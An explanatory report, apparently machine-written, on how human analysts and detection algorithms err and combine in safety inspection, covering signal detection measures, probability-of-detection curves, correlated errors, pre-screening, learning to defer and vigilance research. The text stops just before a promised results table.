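# Human–machine teaming in safety inspection: how analysts and algorithms err, and how well they perform together

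## What safety inspectors and algorithms are asked to detect

Safety inspection is the search for rare defects or threats in large amounts of material, such as reactor welds, railway track, aircraft engine disks and cabin baggage. People did nearly all of this searching for most of the twentieth century. Software now does part of it, usually alongside a person.

The steel lid of a pressurized water reactor has 60 to 80 small openings, or penetrations, for the tubes through which operators control the nuclear reaction. Heat and pressure can damage the metal there, so during a shutdown technicians run an ultrasonic probe over the inside surface of each penetration and record the echoes. *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), an article in the Electric Power Research Institute's *EPRI Journal*, reports that the recordings for one lid come to about four miles of data, of which the signals that deserve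 a second look may fill a quarter of an inch, or roughly one part in a million. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory estimates that one penetration takes about 90 minutes to read, so a whole lid takes roughly 90 to 120 hours. Analysts work through the data in shifts around the clock while the reactor stands idle.

In this report, an analyst is anyone who examines inspection data or images and decides whether a defect or threat is present, including an airport screener at an X-ray monitor. An algorithm is software that marks possible defects, using either rules written by people or patterns learned from data.

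### Search and decision

Human-factors engineers break inspection into steps. *A Work-Centered Approach for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design* (Cabour, Ledoux and Bassetto, 2021), a study of aircraft-engine inspection, lists five: set up the equipment, present the item, search it, decide about it, and respond by sending the item onward and recording the result. Most of the difficulty is in searching and deciding. Searching means covering the whole item and noticing anything that looks odd, and deciding means classifying what was found and comparing it with a standard. For example, the decision might be whether an echo is a crack or just the edge of a weld and, if it is a crack, whether it is long enough to reject the part.

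The split matters because an analyst can miss a crack either by never looking at it or by looking at it and judging it harmless. Better coverage prevents only the first kind of miss. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* reports that too little time leads to missed defects and too much time leads to false alarms, as one would expect if hurried analysts leave areas unsearched and unhurried ones keep reconsidering harmless marks. Colin Drury, who contributed to the paper, had earlier modeled inspection as a search followed by a decision. Across 11 data sets, the correlation between the model's predictions and the observed hits and false alarms exceeded 0.8 in all but one case. He considers people weaker at search than at decision.

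Algorithms have mostly been used for search. Drawing on an earlier review, Cabour and colleagues noted in 2021 that automated systems helped with search and that the more advanced ones also classified defects, but that none of the systems reviewed supported the final decision about the part. The reactor-head tool that EPRI Journal described in 2025 divides the work in much the same way, with the algorithm marking regions of the data for the analyst to judge.

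### Four outcomes and what they cost

An item either has a defect or does not, and a detector (a person or software) either reports one or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. A hit occurs when the detector reports a real defect, and a miss occurs when it fails to report one. A false alarm, which engineers call a false call, occurs when it reports a defect in a sound item, and a correct rejection occurs when it passes a sound item. The hit rate is the share of real defects that the detector reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items that it reports as defective.

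The US Department of Defense handbook *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), for engineers who test inspection systems, gives an example in which 30 of 10,000 items are defective. The prevalence, or share of defective items, is 0.3%. The inspection has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

| | Defect present | No defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a defect | 27 hits | 997 false alarms | 1,024 |
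| Detector reports nothing | 3 misses | 8,973 correct rejections | 8,976 |
| Total | 30 | 9,970 | 10,000 |

Fewer than 3% of the reports are real. This doesn't mean that the inspection is useless, since among the items that pass, defects fall from 3 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,000. But whoever receives the reports will find them wrong 97 times out of 100, and the reason is the low prevalence. Take the same detector to a population with one defect in 10,000 and only about one report in 1,100 would be real. (Rarity also changes how people search, an effect that psychologists have studied in the laboratory.)

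Misses and false alarms have different consequences. A miss can leave a cracked disk in an engine or a weapon on an aircraft, and See and colleagues list injury, death and the loss of expensive equipment among the consequences. After a false alarm, somebody re-inspects, repairs or scraps a sound part. The expense varies. According to the Department of Defense, permitted rework can clear some false calls cheaply, but for other components a single false call is enough to retire the whole component. The inspection in the table produces 37 false alarms for each defect it finds. Leaving aside the cost of the inspection itself, it is worthwhile only where a miss does more than 37 times as much harm as a false alarm, a condition that is easy to meet for an engine disk but hard to meet for a cosmetic scratch.

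### Sensitivity and criterion

Hit rate alone is a poor measure of skill, because an analyst who reports a defect in every item scores 100%. Signal detection theory addresses this problem. It assumes that each item gives the detector some amount of evidence for a defect, such as the apparent strength of an echo for a person or a numerical score for an algorithm. Defective items give more evidence on average than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap. The detector reports a defect when the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity is how well the evidence separates defective items from sound ones, regardless of the criterion.

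Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas. Write H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence from defective items and the average from sound ones. A value of 0 means that the detector cannot tell the two apart. The criterion, c, is the distance of the detector's threshold for reporting a defect from the neutral midpoint between those averages. It is positive if the detector is reluctant to report defects and negative if it reports them readily.

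Suppose an analyst reports 80% of defective items and 5% of sound items as defective. Then z(0.80) = 0.842 and z(0.05) = −1.645, so d′ = 0.842 + 1.645, or about 2.49, and c = −½(0.842 − 1.645), or about 0.40. She distinguishes defective items from sound ones well and leans toward saying "no defect."

If her manager persuades her to adopt a neutral criterion (c = 0), her ability to tell defects from sound items does not change and d′ stays at 2.49, but her hit rate rises to about 89% and her false alarm rate to about 11%. On the 10,000 items in the table, she would find roughly three more defects and raise roughly 570 more false alarms, or about 200 for each extra defect. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed defect is compared with a false alarm, not on her skill. A colleague who matches her original 80% hit rate but raises false alarms on 20% of sound items has a d′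 of only 1.68, a difference that comparing hit rates alone would not show.

Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute this mostly to a change in the inspectors' criterion, which calls for different remedies than a loss of sensitivity would.

d′ is unaffected by the criterion only if the evidence is normally distributed in both groups, with equal variance. Researchers cannot check this from a single pair of hit and false alarm rates; they need graded confidence ratings. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the assumption of equal variance as particularly suspect. Also, z is infinite for rates of 0% and 100%, which are common when a test contains few flaws. The usual fix is to count, say, 10 hits out of 10 as 9.5 out of 10. The resulting d′ depends partly on this correction, and small differences in d′ based on a handful of flaws are not very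 reliable.

The term "sensitivity" can also cause confusion because engineers, including those at the Department of Defense, often use it to mean the hit rate. In signal detection theory, a detector can raise its hit rate without gaining sensitivity, as the analyst above did.

### Probability of detection

Engineers usually want to know how large a flaw must be before an inspection finds it reliably. They plot the probability of detection, POD(*a*), against flaw size, *a*. According to the Department of Defense, the purpose is to establish "the largest crack the system can miss," not the smallest it can find.

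To draw the curve, engineers make specimens that contain flaws of known size. They choose inspectors at random from the people who do the job (sending only the best one would defeat the purpose), record a hit or a miss at each flaw, and fit an S-shaped curve to the results. A common form is

ln[POD(*a*) / (1 − POD(*a*))] = β₀ + β₁ ln *a*

where the fitting procedure picks the values of β₀ and β₁ that make the observed hits and misses most likely. The size at which the curve reaches 90% is a90. But a90 is only a best estimate, and about half the time it comes out too small. So engineers prefer a more cautious figure, a90/95, which would exceed the true a90 in 95% of similar experiments.

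The confidence bound is easiest to follow with flaws of one size. If an inspection found only 90% of them, it would still find 29 in a row with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. A score of 29 out of 29 is therefore just enough to claim a hit rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, but 28 out of 29 is not. Fitting a curve lets engineers pool flaws of many sizes, but they still need many specimens. The Department of Defense asks for at least 60 flawed sites when the result is a hit or miss, with at least three times as many unflawed sites, and the European inspection-qualification network ENIQ supports the same minimum of 60 flaws. *Derivation and use of probability of detection curves in the nuclear industry* explains that such curves are common in aeronautics but rarer in European nuclear work, largely because representative flaws are hard to obtain in sufficient numbers.

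A published curve can also mislead. The testing standard *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* ties the result to a specific set of examination parameters, so a new probe or a different part may need a new curve. The Department of Defense shows data from four engine disks, none of which fits the "average" curve. In another of its examples, aSbadly chosen curve shape gave individual inspectors a90 values of over an inch, although they had missed none of the 12 flaws larger than about 0.15 inch.

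The Department of Defense advises against the display that psychologists favor, the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the criterion moves. It objects that the plot ignores both flaw size and prevalence. The complaint about size is fair. The complaint about prevalence applies just as well to a POD curve, which doesn't contain it either. And the two approaches are closer than the quarrel suggests. Rearranging the formula for d′ gives

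POD(*a*) = Φ[d′(*a*) + z(F)]

where Φ reverses z and turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. With the false alarm rate at 5%, a detector finds 26% of the flaws that are large enough to give a d′ of 1, 64% of those that give a d′ of 2, and 91% of those that give a d′ of 3. On the theory's assumptions, then, a POD curve traces how sensitivity grows with flaw size at one fixed criterion. Relax the criterion and the whole curve rises, along with the false alarms, so a POD curve without a false alarm rate beside it is of little use.

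### Ways to pair an analyst with an algorithm

In pre-screening, the algorithm processes all the data first and the analyst reviews only what it flags. The Swedish utility Vattenfall chose this arrangement for reactor heads at its Ringhals plant in 2025, after field trials in which, EPRI Journal reports, the algorithm flagged about 3% of the data. Pre-screening can save much of the analyst's reading, but if she skips the other 97%, she will miss any crack it contains, however skilled she is.

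In independent double reading, the analyst and the algorithm each judge every item without seeing the other's answer. A rule then combines their answers by reporting a defect if either detects one, reporting it only if both do, or sending disagreements to a third person. The either-one rule catches more defects but raises more false alarms, and the both-agree rule does the reverse. Although the two readers work independently, their errors may not be independent, since both can miss the same crack because it is faint. The Department of Defense makes a related point that repeating the test in its 10,000-item example would not weed out the false alarms, because the repeat results would not be independent of the originals.

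When an algorithm is used for advice, the analyst sees its output, often a box around a suspicious region, and makes the decision. See and colleagues describe automated help in baggage screening as software that assists with the error-prone search and leaves the final decision to the officer. The officer can overrule the software, but her judgment is no longer independent of it. Advice can also become pre-screening in practice. An analyst who receives a list of flagged regions along with the full data may read all the data at first and later read only the flagged regions.

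The analyst and the algorithm can also look for different kinds of defect. On a production line, machines may measure dimensions, which Drury says they do faster and more accurately than people, while a person looks for scratches and other blemishes. Neither checks the other's work, so the team's performance depends on how well each detects its own kind of defect and whether every kind has been assigned to one of them.

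### Known flaws and unknown ones

Measuring how well any arrangement works requires ground truth, the facts about which items are really defective. Test organizers know where the flaws are and can mark every answer, but in service mostly nobody knows. Flagged parts get a second look, so many false alarms come to light, but a missed crack counts as a correct rejection until a later inspection or a failure exposes it. Without a count of all the defects, nobody can calculate a hit rate. Drury, quoted by Cabour and colleagues, observed that inspectors usually have no knowledge of their success during the task, and the same is true of their managers. Test conditions, however, are artificial. The Department of Defense recommends at most one flawed site for every three sound ones, a prevalence of 25%, and expects a good ultrasonic probability-of-detection (POD) experiment to include enough small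 flaws that about a third go undetected. The same analyst could therefore score 67% in a test and look faultless over ten years of service, with no change in her ability, because her test score depends on which flaws the organizers chose and her service record leaves out any misses that nobody has discovered.

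## Theory: when two imperfect detectors are better than one

The simplest argument for pairing an analyst with an algorithm comes from multiplying their miss rates. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) considers a laboratory worker who notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that notices 60%. The worker misses 20% and the assistant misses 40%, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. By this calculation, a fairly weak assistant raises the share of hazards found from 80% to 92%. Radpour was replying to LabSafety Bench, which tested how well AI models recognize laboratory hazards and concluded that the models were unsafe to deploy because they scored below 70%.

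Radpour is right that a detector too weak to work alone can still be useful as a check on someone else. But the multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning the assistant is no more likely to miss a hazard the worker missed than one the worker noticed. If the two tend to miss the same hazards, the pair misses more than 8%.

### How overlapping errors shrink the gain

Write m₁ and m₂ for the two miss rates. The share of defects that both detectors miss is

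P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + φ√[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

The first term is the figure for independent errors. The second is the overlap, which grows with the error correlation, φ. This correlation is 0 when a miss by one detector does not change the probability that the other misses, and positive when they tend to miss the same items. The formula is the definition of a correlation, rearranged. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies it to errors of any kind.

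For a value of φ, one has to borrow. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a φ of 0.41 between people and AI models on tasks such as spotting deceptive or unsafe behavior by AI systems. Those are not inspection tasks, and this φ covers wrong answers of every sort rather than misses alone, so the number serves only as an illustration. Putting it into the formula gives

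P(both miss) = 0.08 + 0.41 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.16

The pair now misses 16% of hazards, and the gain over the worker alone falls from 12 points to 4. The gain also shrinks in two more cases that Radpour gives, one with a better assistant and one with a tired worker on a night shift.

| Worker's hit rate | Assistant's hit rate | Gain over the worker, independent errors | Gain over the worker, φ = 0.41 |
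|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 12 points | 4.0 points |
| 80% | 70% | 14 points | 6.5 points |
| 50% | 70% | 35 points | 25.6 points |

The tired worker still gains a lot, but mostly because the assistant is the better detector and would find 70% of the hazards alone. Complementarity requires comparing the pair with its better member. In the last row, the pair's detection rate is 15 points higher than the assistant's if their errors are independent, and under 6 points higher if φ is 0.41.

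In the first row, the gain disappears altogether when φ reaches 0.61. At that point the assistant misses everything that the worker misses, and φ can go no higher, because a pair cannot jointly miss more than the better member misses alone. (Only detectors with equal miss rates can have a φ of 1.)

Radpour calls correlated errors the most dangerous case, but argues that the errors of an advisory AI are largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention, since software doesn't tire or get tunnel vision. That is plausible for lapses, but much less so for defects that are hard to see. Suppose that half of all defects are clear and half are faint. The analyst finds every clear defect and 60% of the faint ones, while the algorithm finds 90% of the clear ones and 30% of the faint ones. Overall they find 80% and 60%, as before. Even if their errors are independent within each group, together they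 still miss 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%, of the faint defects. That is 14% of all defects, and φ is about 0.31.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) treats independence as an idealized setting in which neither party has access to the other's output. That separation is necessary for independence but may not be enough, as in this example, where nobody has seen anybody else's answer. The example also shows that φ depends on the set of defects as much as on the pair of detectors. If the test had contained only faint defects, φ would have been zero and the pair would have missed 28% of them.

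### Reporting if either does, or only if both do

Radpour's calculation counts a hazard as caught if either detector catches it. It leaves out false alarms, which Radpour regards as friction rather than catastrophe, but they can cause a great deal of friction when defects are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 items are defective. The analyst has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and the algorithm has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Assume for now that their errors are independent for both defective and sound items.

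If the pair reports a defect whenever either member does, it misses a defect only when both members miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, of the time. But it passes a sound item only when both members pass it, which happens 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, of the time, so its false alarm rate is 14.5%. If the pair reports a defect only when both members do, its hit rate is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, and its false alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%.

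| | Defects found, of 10 | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 8.0 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| Algorithm alone | 9.0 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Report if either reports | 9.8 | about 1,450 | 0.7% |
| Report only if both report | 7.2 | about 50 | 12.6% |

Switching from the both rule to the either rule finds 2.6 more defects and adds about 1,400 false alarms, or about 540 for each extra defect. So the either rule is preferable here only if a miss does more than 540 times as much harm as a false alarm. Campagner and colleagues note that the both rule may do better when prevalence is low and the either rule when it is high, which is true if every error counts the same. With these detectors, the either rule would make fewer errors only if more than 35% of the items were defective, which almost never happens in safety inspection. The reason to prefer it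 for reactor welds is therefore the harm a missed crack would do.

The pair is more sensitive than either detector alone, whichever rule it follows. The analyst's d′ is 2.49 and the algorithm's is 2.56, compared with 3.11 for the pair under the "either" rule and 3.16 under the "both" rule. The rules differ mainly in criterion, which is −0.50 (quick to report) under the "either" rule and 1.00 (slow to report) under the "both" rule.

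This gain, however, depends on the two detectors making independent errors. Suppose φ is 0.41 for misses and for false alarms. The either rule then finds 93% of defects instead of 98%. The both rule loses its main advantage, because the analyst now flags many of the same harmless marks as the algorithm, and its false alarms rise from about 50 to about 320. The two rules now have d′ values of 2.67 and 2.59, compared with 2.56 for the algorithm alone, so a correlation of this size removes nearly all the sensitivity that the second detector seemed to add.

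### The limit on pre-screening

In pre-screening, a defect ends up in the report only if the algorithm flags it and the analyst then confirms it. This is the both rule again, except that the analyst never gives an opinion on most of the items. The pair's hit rate is therefore

H(pair) = H(algorithm) × H(analyst, on the defects that the algorithm flagged)

With the rates above, the algorithm and the analyst together find 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of the defects. A perfect analyst would raise this to at most 90%, because one defect in ten is in material she never sees. To match the 80% she would have found by reading everything herself, she would have to find 89% of the flagged defects.

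She might manage it. If the errors overlap, the defects that the algorithm flags are on average the easier ones. The algorithm flags 9 defective items and 999 sound ones, so she reads about 1,000 items instead of 10,000. That also gives her more time for each item and raises the prevalence of defects from 0.1% to 0.9%. In general, flagging multiplies the odds of a defect by the algorithm's hit rate divided by its false alarm rate, which is 9 here. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so the ninefold rise in prevalence could improve her hit rate. But the pair can't catch more than the 90% of defects that the algorithm flags.

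To raise that ceiling, the algorithm has to flag more items. On the usual assumptions, an algorithm with a d′ of 2.56 could flag 98% of the defects if it also flagged 30% of the sound items. The analyst would then have about 3,000 items to read, with a prevalence of 0.3%, losing some of the time saved and some of the enrichment. If she still found only 80% of the flagged defects, the pair would find 78% of all defects, slightly less than the 80% she would find by reading everything. When errors are independent and her hit rate stays the same, pre-screening saves time and reduces false alarms, but the pair never finds more defects than she would alone.

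At the Ringhals plant, the loss therefore depends on how many cracks the algorithm fails to flag. To find out, someone has to read a sample of the unflagged data or test the algorithm on known flaws.

### Opportunity and risk

The either and both rules use only two yes-or-no answers about each item. A rule that used more information could choose the analyst's answer in some disagreements and the algorithm's in others. Shi and colleagues define two quantities that limit what any such rule can gain. The opportunity, Ω, is the share of items on which the human is right and the algorithm is wrong. The risk, R, is the share on which the human is wrong and the algorithm is right. The names make sense if the algorithm's answer is the default, because switching to the human's answer can then either correct an error or introduce one.

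Let B be the share of items on which both are right. Then

analyst's accuracy = B + Ω

algorithm's accuracy = B + R

accuracy with perfect selection = B + Ω + R

The better member's accuracy is B plus whichever of Ω and R is larger. Subtracting this from the accuracy with perfect selection leaves the smaller of the two:

gain over the better member = min(Ω, R)

If the algorithm is right on every item that the analyst gets right, the opportunity is zero and there is nothing to gain, even if the algorithm is far from perfect. In the laboratory example, counting only the real hazards, the opportunity is 32% and the risk is 12% when errors are independent, and perfect selection gains 12 points. With φ at 0.41, the opportunity falls to 24%, the risk to 4%, and the gain to 4 points. These gains are the same as before because any report of a real hazard is correct, so reporting whenever either detector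 does is perfect selection among real hazards.

Among sound items, the perfect selector gives the same results as the both rule, for the same reason. But nobody knows in advance which items are sound, and when two detectors disagree, knowing which one is right amounts to knowing whether the item is defective. Perfect selection therefore sets an upper limit on the pair's performance, but nobody could use it as a procedure.

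Campagner and colleagues prove what an imperfect selector must achieve for the pair to be more accurate than either member. If the pair keeps every answer on which the analyst and the algorithm agree, it outperforms both exactly when its answers to disagreements are right more often than wrong, both when it adopts the analyst's answer and when it adopts the algorithm's. The pair's answer differs from the algorithm's only when it adopts the analyst's, so those cases alone determine whether it is more accurate than the algorithm. Likewise, the cases where it adopts the algorithm's answer determine whether it is more accurate than the analyst.

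But accuracy is a misleading measure when defects are rare. In the 10,000-item example with independent errors, the both rule passes this test easily because it is right on 99.5% of items, against 95% for the analyst and 90% for the algorithm. Yet it finds fewer defects than either. A detector that never reported anything would be right on 99.9% of items. For the theorem to be of much use in safety inspection, engineers need to count opportunity and risk separately for defective and sound items, or weight each error by the harm it does.

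### Weighting answers by confidence

A selector needs some clue about who is right, and confidence is an obvious one. In the simplest case, reports have no grades of confidence. The analyst reports 80% of defective items and 5% of sound ones, so a report from her multiplies the odds of a defect by 16. A flag from the algorithm multiplies them by 9. If their errors are independent, a report from both multiplies the odds by 144, from 10:9,990 to 1,440:9,990. The probability of a defect is then 12.6%, the figure in the table for the both rule.

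Suppose the analyst also says whether she is sure, and that she makes "sure" reports on 40% of defective items and 0.5% of sound ones, and "unsure" reports on 40% and 4.5%. Her overall rates are the same as before, but a sure report multiplies the odds of a defect by 80 and an unsure one by only about 9. The absence of a flag from the algorithm divides the odds by 9. An unsure report on an unflagged item thus leaves the probability of a defect at 0.1%, where it started, while a sure report raises it to 0.9%. The either rule would send both items for a second look, but a rule that weighs confidence could send only the item with the sure report.

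In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) built a fuller version of this calculation and tried it on photographs. They asked 145 people to sort distorted images into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks gave a probability for each category for the same images. In the model, every person and network has a hidden score for each category, which is higher on average for the correct one, and the human and machine scores may be correlated. The researchers used images with known answers to estimate how well the scores separate right from wrong, how people turn scores into confidence ratings, and how strongly the human and machine scores are correlated. The model can then combine a person's and a network's answers to calculate the most probable category for a new image.

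On the most distorted images, human–machine pairs were right 74.8% of the time when the model used both kinds of confidence and 67.4% when it used neither. Machine confidence accounted for more of this than human confidence, probably because the networks rated all 16 categories while people rated only the one they chose. (By complementarity, Steyvers and colleagues mean that a human–machine pair beats both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. That is a useful comparison for a manager choosing between an algorithm and a second analyst, but it is not the same as beating the better member.)

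Adapted to a choice between defect and no defect, their expression for the strength of a human–machine pair becomes

d′(pair) = √[(d′₁² + d′₂² − 2ρd′₁d′₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

where ρ is the correlation between the two detectors' evidence, as distinct from φ, the correlation between their errors. For the analyst and algorithm above, with uncorrelated evidence, it gives a d′ of 3.57, compared with about 3.1 for the either and both rules, which throw the grades of confidence away. With ρ at 0.4 the figure is 3.02, and with ρ at 0.7 it is 2.74. If the false alarm rate is held at 5%, these correspond to hit rates of 97%, 92% and 86%. The algorithm alone would reach 82%.

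All of this works only if confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment with AI advisers that were all 66% accurate, in which human–AI pairs gained more over their better member when the adviser's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Setting the weights also requires data. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the theoretical analysis by Steyvers and colleagues assumes the model's parameters are known. An inspection team with a few dozen known flaws could estimate these parameters only roughly, especially the correlation.

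A more basic problem arises when the analyst sees the algorithm's answer before giving her own. The people and networks in the photograph experiment worked separately, so each answer added its own evidence. An analyst who has seen a flag may be confident partly because of it, and a formula fitted to her unaided work would then count the same evidence twice. In the extreme case, she repeats the algorithm's answer every time. Her report then adds nothing, so the probability of a defect after both reports is 0.9%, but the formula would still multiply the odds by 144 and give 12.6%.

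Refitting the model to judgments made with advice would correct how it combines them, but it wouldn't make the analyst's judgment independent of the algorithm's again. In principle, the analyst could discount what the advice repeats herself. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that advice never makes an ideal decision-maker worse, because she uses only the part she did not already know. The more the algorithm's information overlaps with hers, the less she gains. How close real analysts come to this ideal is an empirical question.

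### Learning to defer

Another approach is to give each item to one member only. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, call it learning to defer. For each item, the algorithm either answers, and its answer stands, or passes the item to a person, who decides alone. An older method, rejection learning, charges the algorithm a fixed penalty for each pass, so it passes whenever it is unsure enough. Madras and colleagues replace the fixed penalty with the loss that the person would incur on that particular item. Training then minimizes

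total loss = Σ[(1 − s) × algorithm's loss + s × person's loss]

where s is 1 if the algorithm passes the item and 0 if it answers.

Their example is an algorithm that is bad at recognizing melanomas without pigment. Under rejection learning, it would pass such cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the algorithm should answer despite its low confidence. It should also pass the doctor a case on which its confidence is fairly high if the doctor is more reliable still.

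Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best possible rule for when all errors are equally serious. The algorithm should pass an item to the person whenever the person is at least as likely to be right. They also explain why training the algorithm and the passing rule together works better. If items fall into two groups and the expert classifies the larger one perfectly, a simple algorithm trained to do well on all items may do badly on both groups. If it is trained with the passing rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and specialize in the smaller one.

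For inspection, a miss has to count for more than a false alarm. In the 10,000-item example, an item that the algorithm doesn't flag has about one chance in 9,000 of being defective. Answering "no defect" for every unflagged item is therefore right 99.99% of the time, and no analyst with a 5% false alarm rate can match that. A rule that only counted errors would never pass her an unflagged item, so, as in pre-screening, she would never see the defects that the algorithm missed. Both papers allow for other losses, so engineers can give misses more weight, but they have to decide how much.

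Learning-to-defer methods also assume that the person's performance doesn't change. Madras and colleagues describe the human decision-maker as a "fixed, unknown black-box." Mozannar and Sontag learn from samples of the expert's decisions, which in their setup do not depend on the algorithm's output. Shi and colleagues object that this assumption ignores how the assistance itself affects the person's competence.

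Suppose an analyst working unaided judges 85% of suspicious echoes near welds correctly and the algorithm judges 70% correctly. The rule learns to pass her these echoes. If the software also displays the algorithm's tentative answer, and this lowers her accuracy to 65%, each pass makes the result worse on average, even though the rule is following her records correctly. The original design avoids this problem by hiding the answer, but others remain. She can still infer that a passed echo was a difficult case, and a queue of passed echoes is likely to contain more defects than her ordinary work. Her records from ordinary shifts may be a poor guide to how she judges such a queue, so the rule would need fresh data from analysts working on passed items.

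## Laboratory experiments on people watching for rare events

The calculations for pairs assumed that the analyst had a fixed hit rate of 80% and false alarm rate of 5%. Real people's rates change, even when the images stay equally difficult. People tend to detect a smaller share of targets the longer they watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. They also miss a larger share when targets are rare, no matter how long they have been watching, which is called the low-prevalence effect. The two effects are easy to confuse because long, dull watches usually have few targets.

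### Decline with time on task

Norman Mackworth devised the classic vigilance test in the 1940s, with wartime radar operators in mind. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (Chan and Chan, 2022) describes how people watched a clock hand tick forward and reported an occasional double tick. They had only one hand to watch and didn't need to search for anything, but they still missed more double ticks as time went on. A rising miss rate in such a test could come from waiting for rare signals or just from getting tired.

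*Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich, 2021) compared watching for frequent events with watching for rare ones. People watched dots move along marked paths toward an object in the middle of the screen. Each dot was supposed to turn away before reaching the object, and if one didn't, they had to press a button before it hit. In one condition half of the relevant dots failed to turn, and in the other only 6% did. Each condition lasted about 30 minutes, in blocks of 110 seconds.

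When targets were frequent, people missed 29% of them in the first block and about 17% from the fifth block on. When targets were rare, they missed 40% in the first block and 76% in the last. Their reactions also got faster when targets were frequent and slower when they were rare. Since the task and its length were the same, tiredness alone can't explain the difference.

The 76% is unreliable, though. Each rare-target block held only two targets, against 16 in a frequent-target block, so a person could score only 0%, 50% or 100%. The steady divergence across blocks is better evidence than any one block, and the researchers found good evidence of a gap from the fourth block onward.

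Psychologists disagree about why people get worse. Some think sustained attention uses up a limited resource, while others think the task gives people too little to do, so their minds wander. If attention is being used up, performance should fall faster on harder tasks. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues cite an experiment in which this happened. Over 10 minutes, detection of high-contrast targets fell from 97% to 93%, while detection of low-contrast targets fell from 95% to 83%. But people whose minds wander would probably miss faint targets first too, so this result does little to distinguish the two explanations. In the moving-dots experiment, the people with eight times as many targets improved, which fits mind-wandering better. A cleaner test would make the task more interesting without making it easier or adding rest. That should help if people are bored and do little if their attention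 is depleted.

A third possibility is that people see as well as before but adopt a stricter criterion. False alarms can help test this. Suppose an analyst starts with the usual hit rate of 80% and false alarm rate of 5%, and after some hours her hit rate has fallen to 60%. Her false alarm rate will depend on what caused the fall.

| What has changed | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
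| Nothing yet | 80% | 5% | 2.49 |
| Defects look less distinct to her | 60% | 5% | 1.90 |
| She searches only three quarters of each image | 60% | 3.8% | 2.03 |
| She requires more evidence | 60% | 1.3% | 2.49 |

(The third case assumes that defects and harmless look-alikes are spread evenly over the image.)

Ghylin, Drury and colleagues (2007), in *Temporal effects in a security inspection task*, gave certified airport screeners X-ray images to inspect for four hours, or 1,000 images. Hits and false alarms both fell between the first hour and the fourth. Ghylin and colleagues concluded that the screeners' sensitivity (their ability to tell threats from harmless objects) had stayed the same, but their criterion had shifted, making them less ready to report a threat. A drop in sensitivity alone would have left false alarms level or raised them.

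They also found that the screeners spent a smaller share of their time on each image actively searching it, and attribute part of the decline to this. As the table shows, a shorter search also lowers both rates. But encouraging a screener to report more readily won't help her find a knife in a corner of the bag that she no longer looks at.

Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025), in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, had 56 people watch a stream of images, most lasting 0.8 seconds, and respond to the few that lasted 1.2 seconds. Over time d′ (sensitivity) fell and c (caution about responding) rose, so they concluded that people had become both less sensitive and more cautious. The second conclusion is doubtful, because c is measured from the midpoint between the average evidence from short images and from long ones, and that midpoint moves when d′ falls. If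 a person's threshold stays the same, c rises by half the fall in d′. In their data d′ fell by 0.093 per unit of time, half of which is 0.047, and c rose by 0.052. The loss of sensitivity could therefore explain nearly all of the apparent increase in caution, with hardly any change in false alarms.

Differences between the tasks may explain why the results differ. A half-second lapse is enough to miss a fleeting target for good, whereas an X-ray image stays on the screen until the screener moves on. Most inspection of recorded data is more like X-ray screening.

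In 2019 Sterchi and colleagues also warned that researchers who rely on d′ can mistake a shift in criterion for a change in sensitivity when the assumption of equal variance fails. Threats in baggage range from an obvious pistol to a few wires, so their evidence may well vary more than the evidence from harmless bags. If the evidence from defects varied 1.5 times as much as the evidence from sound items, an analyst who found 80% of defects with false alarms on 5% of sound items would find only 65% after becoming strict enough to cut her false alarms to 1%. Her d′ would rise from 2.49 to 2.71, although her ability to tell defects from sound items would not have changed. Similarly, if measured sensitivity holds steady over four hours while the criterion tightens, some real loss of sensitivity could go unnoticed.

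### Misses caused by rarity

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among other objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the displays did.

Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, repeated this kind of search with 100 students and reported false alarms along with misses. These are the results from sessions without a camera:

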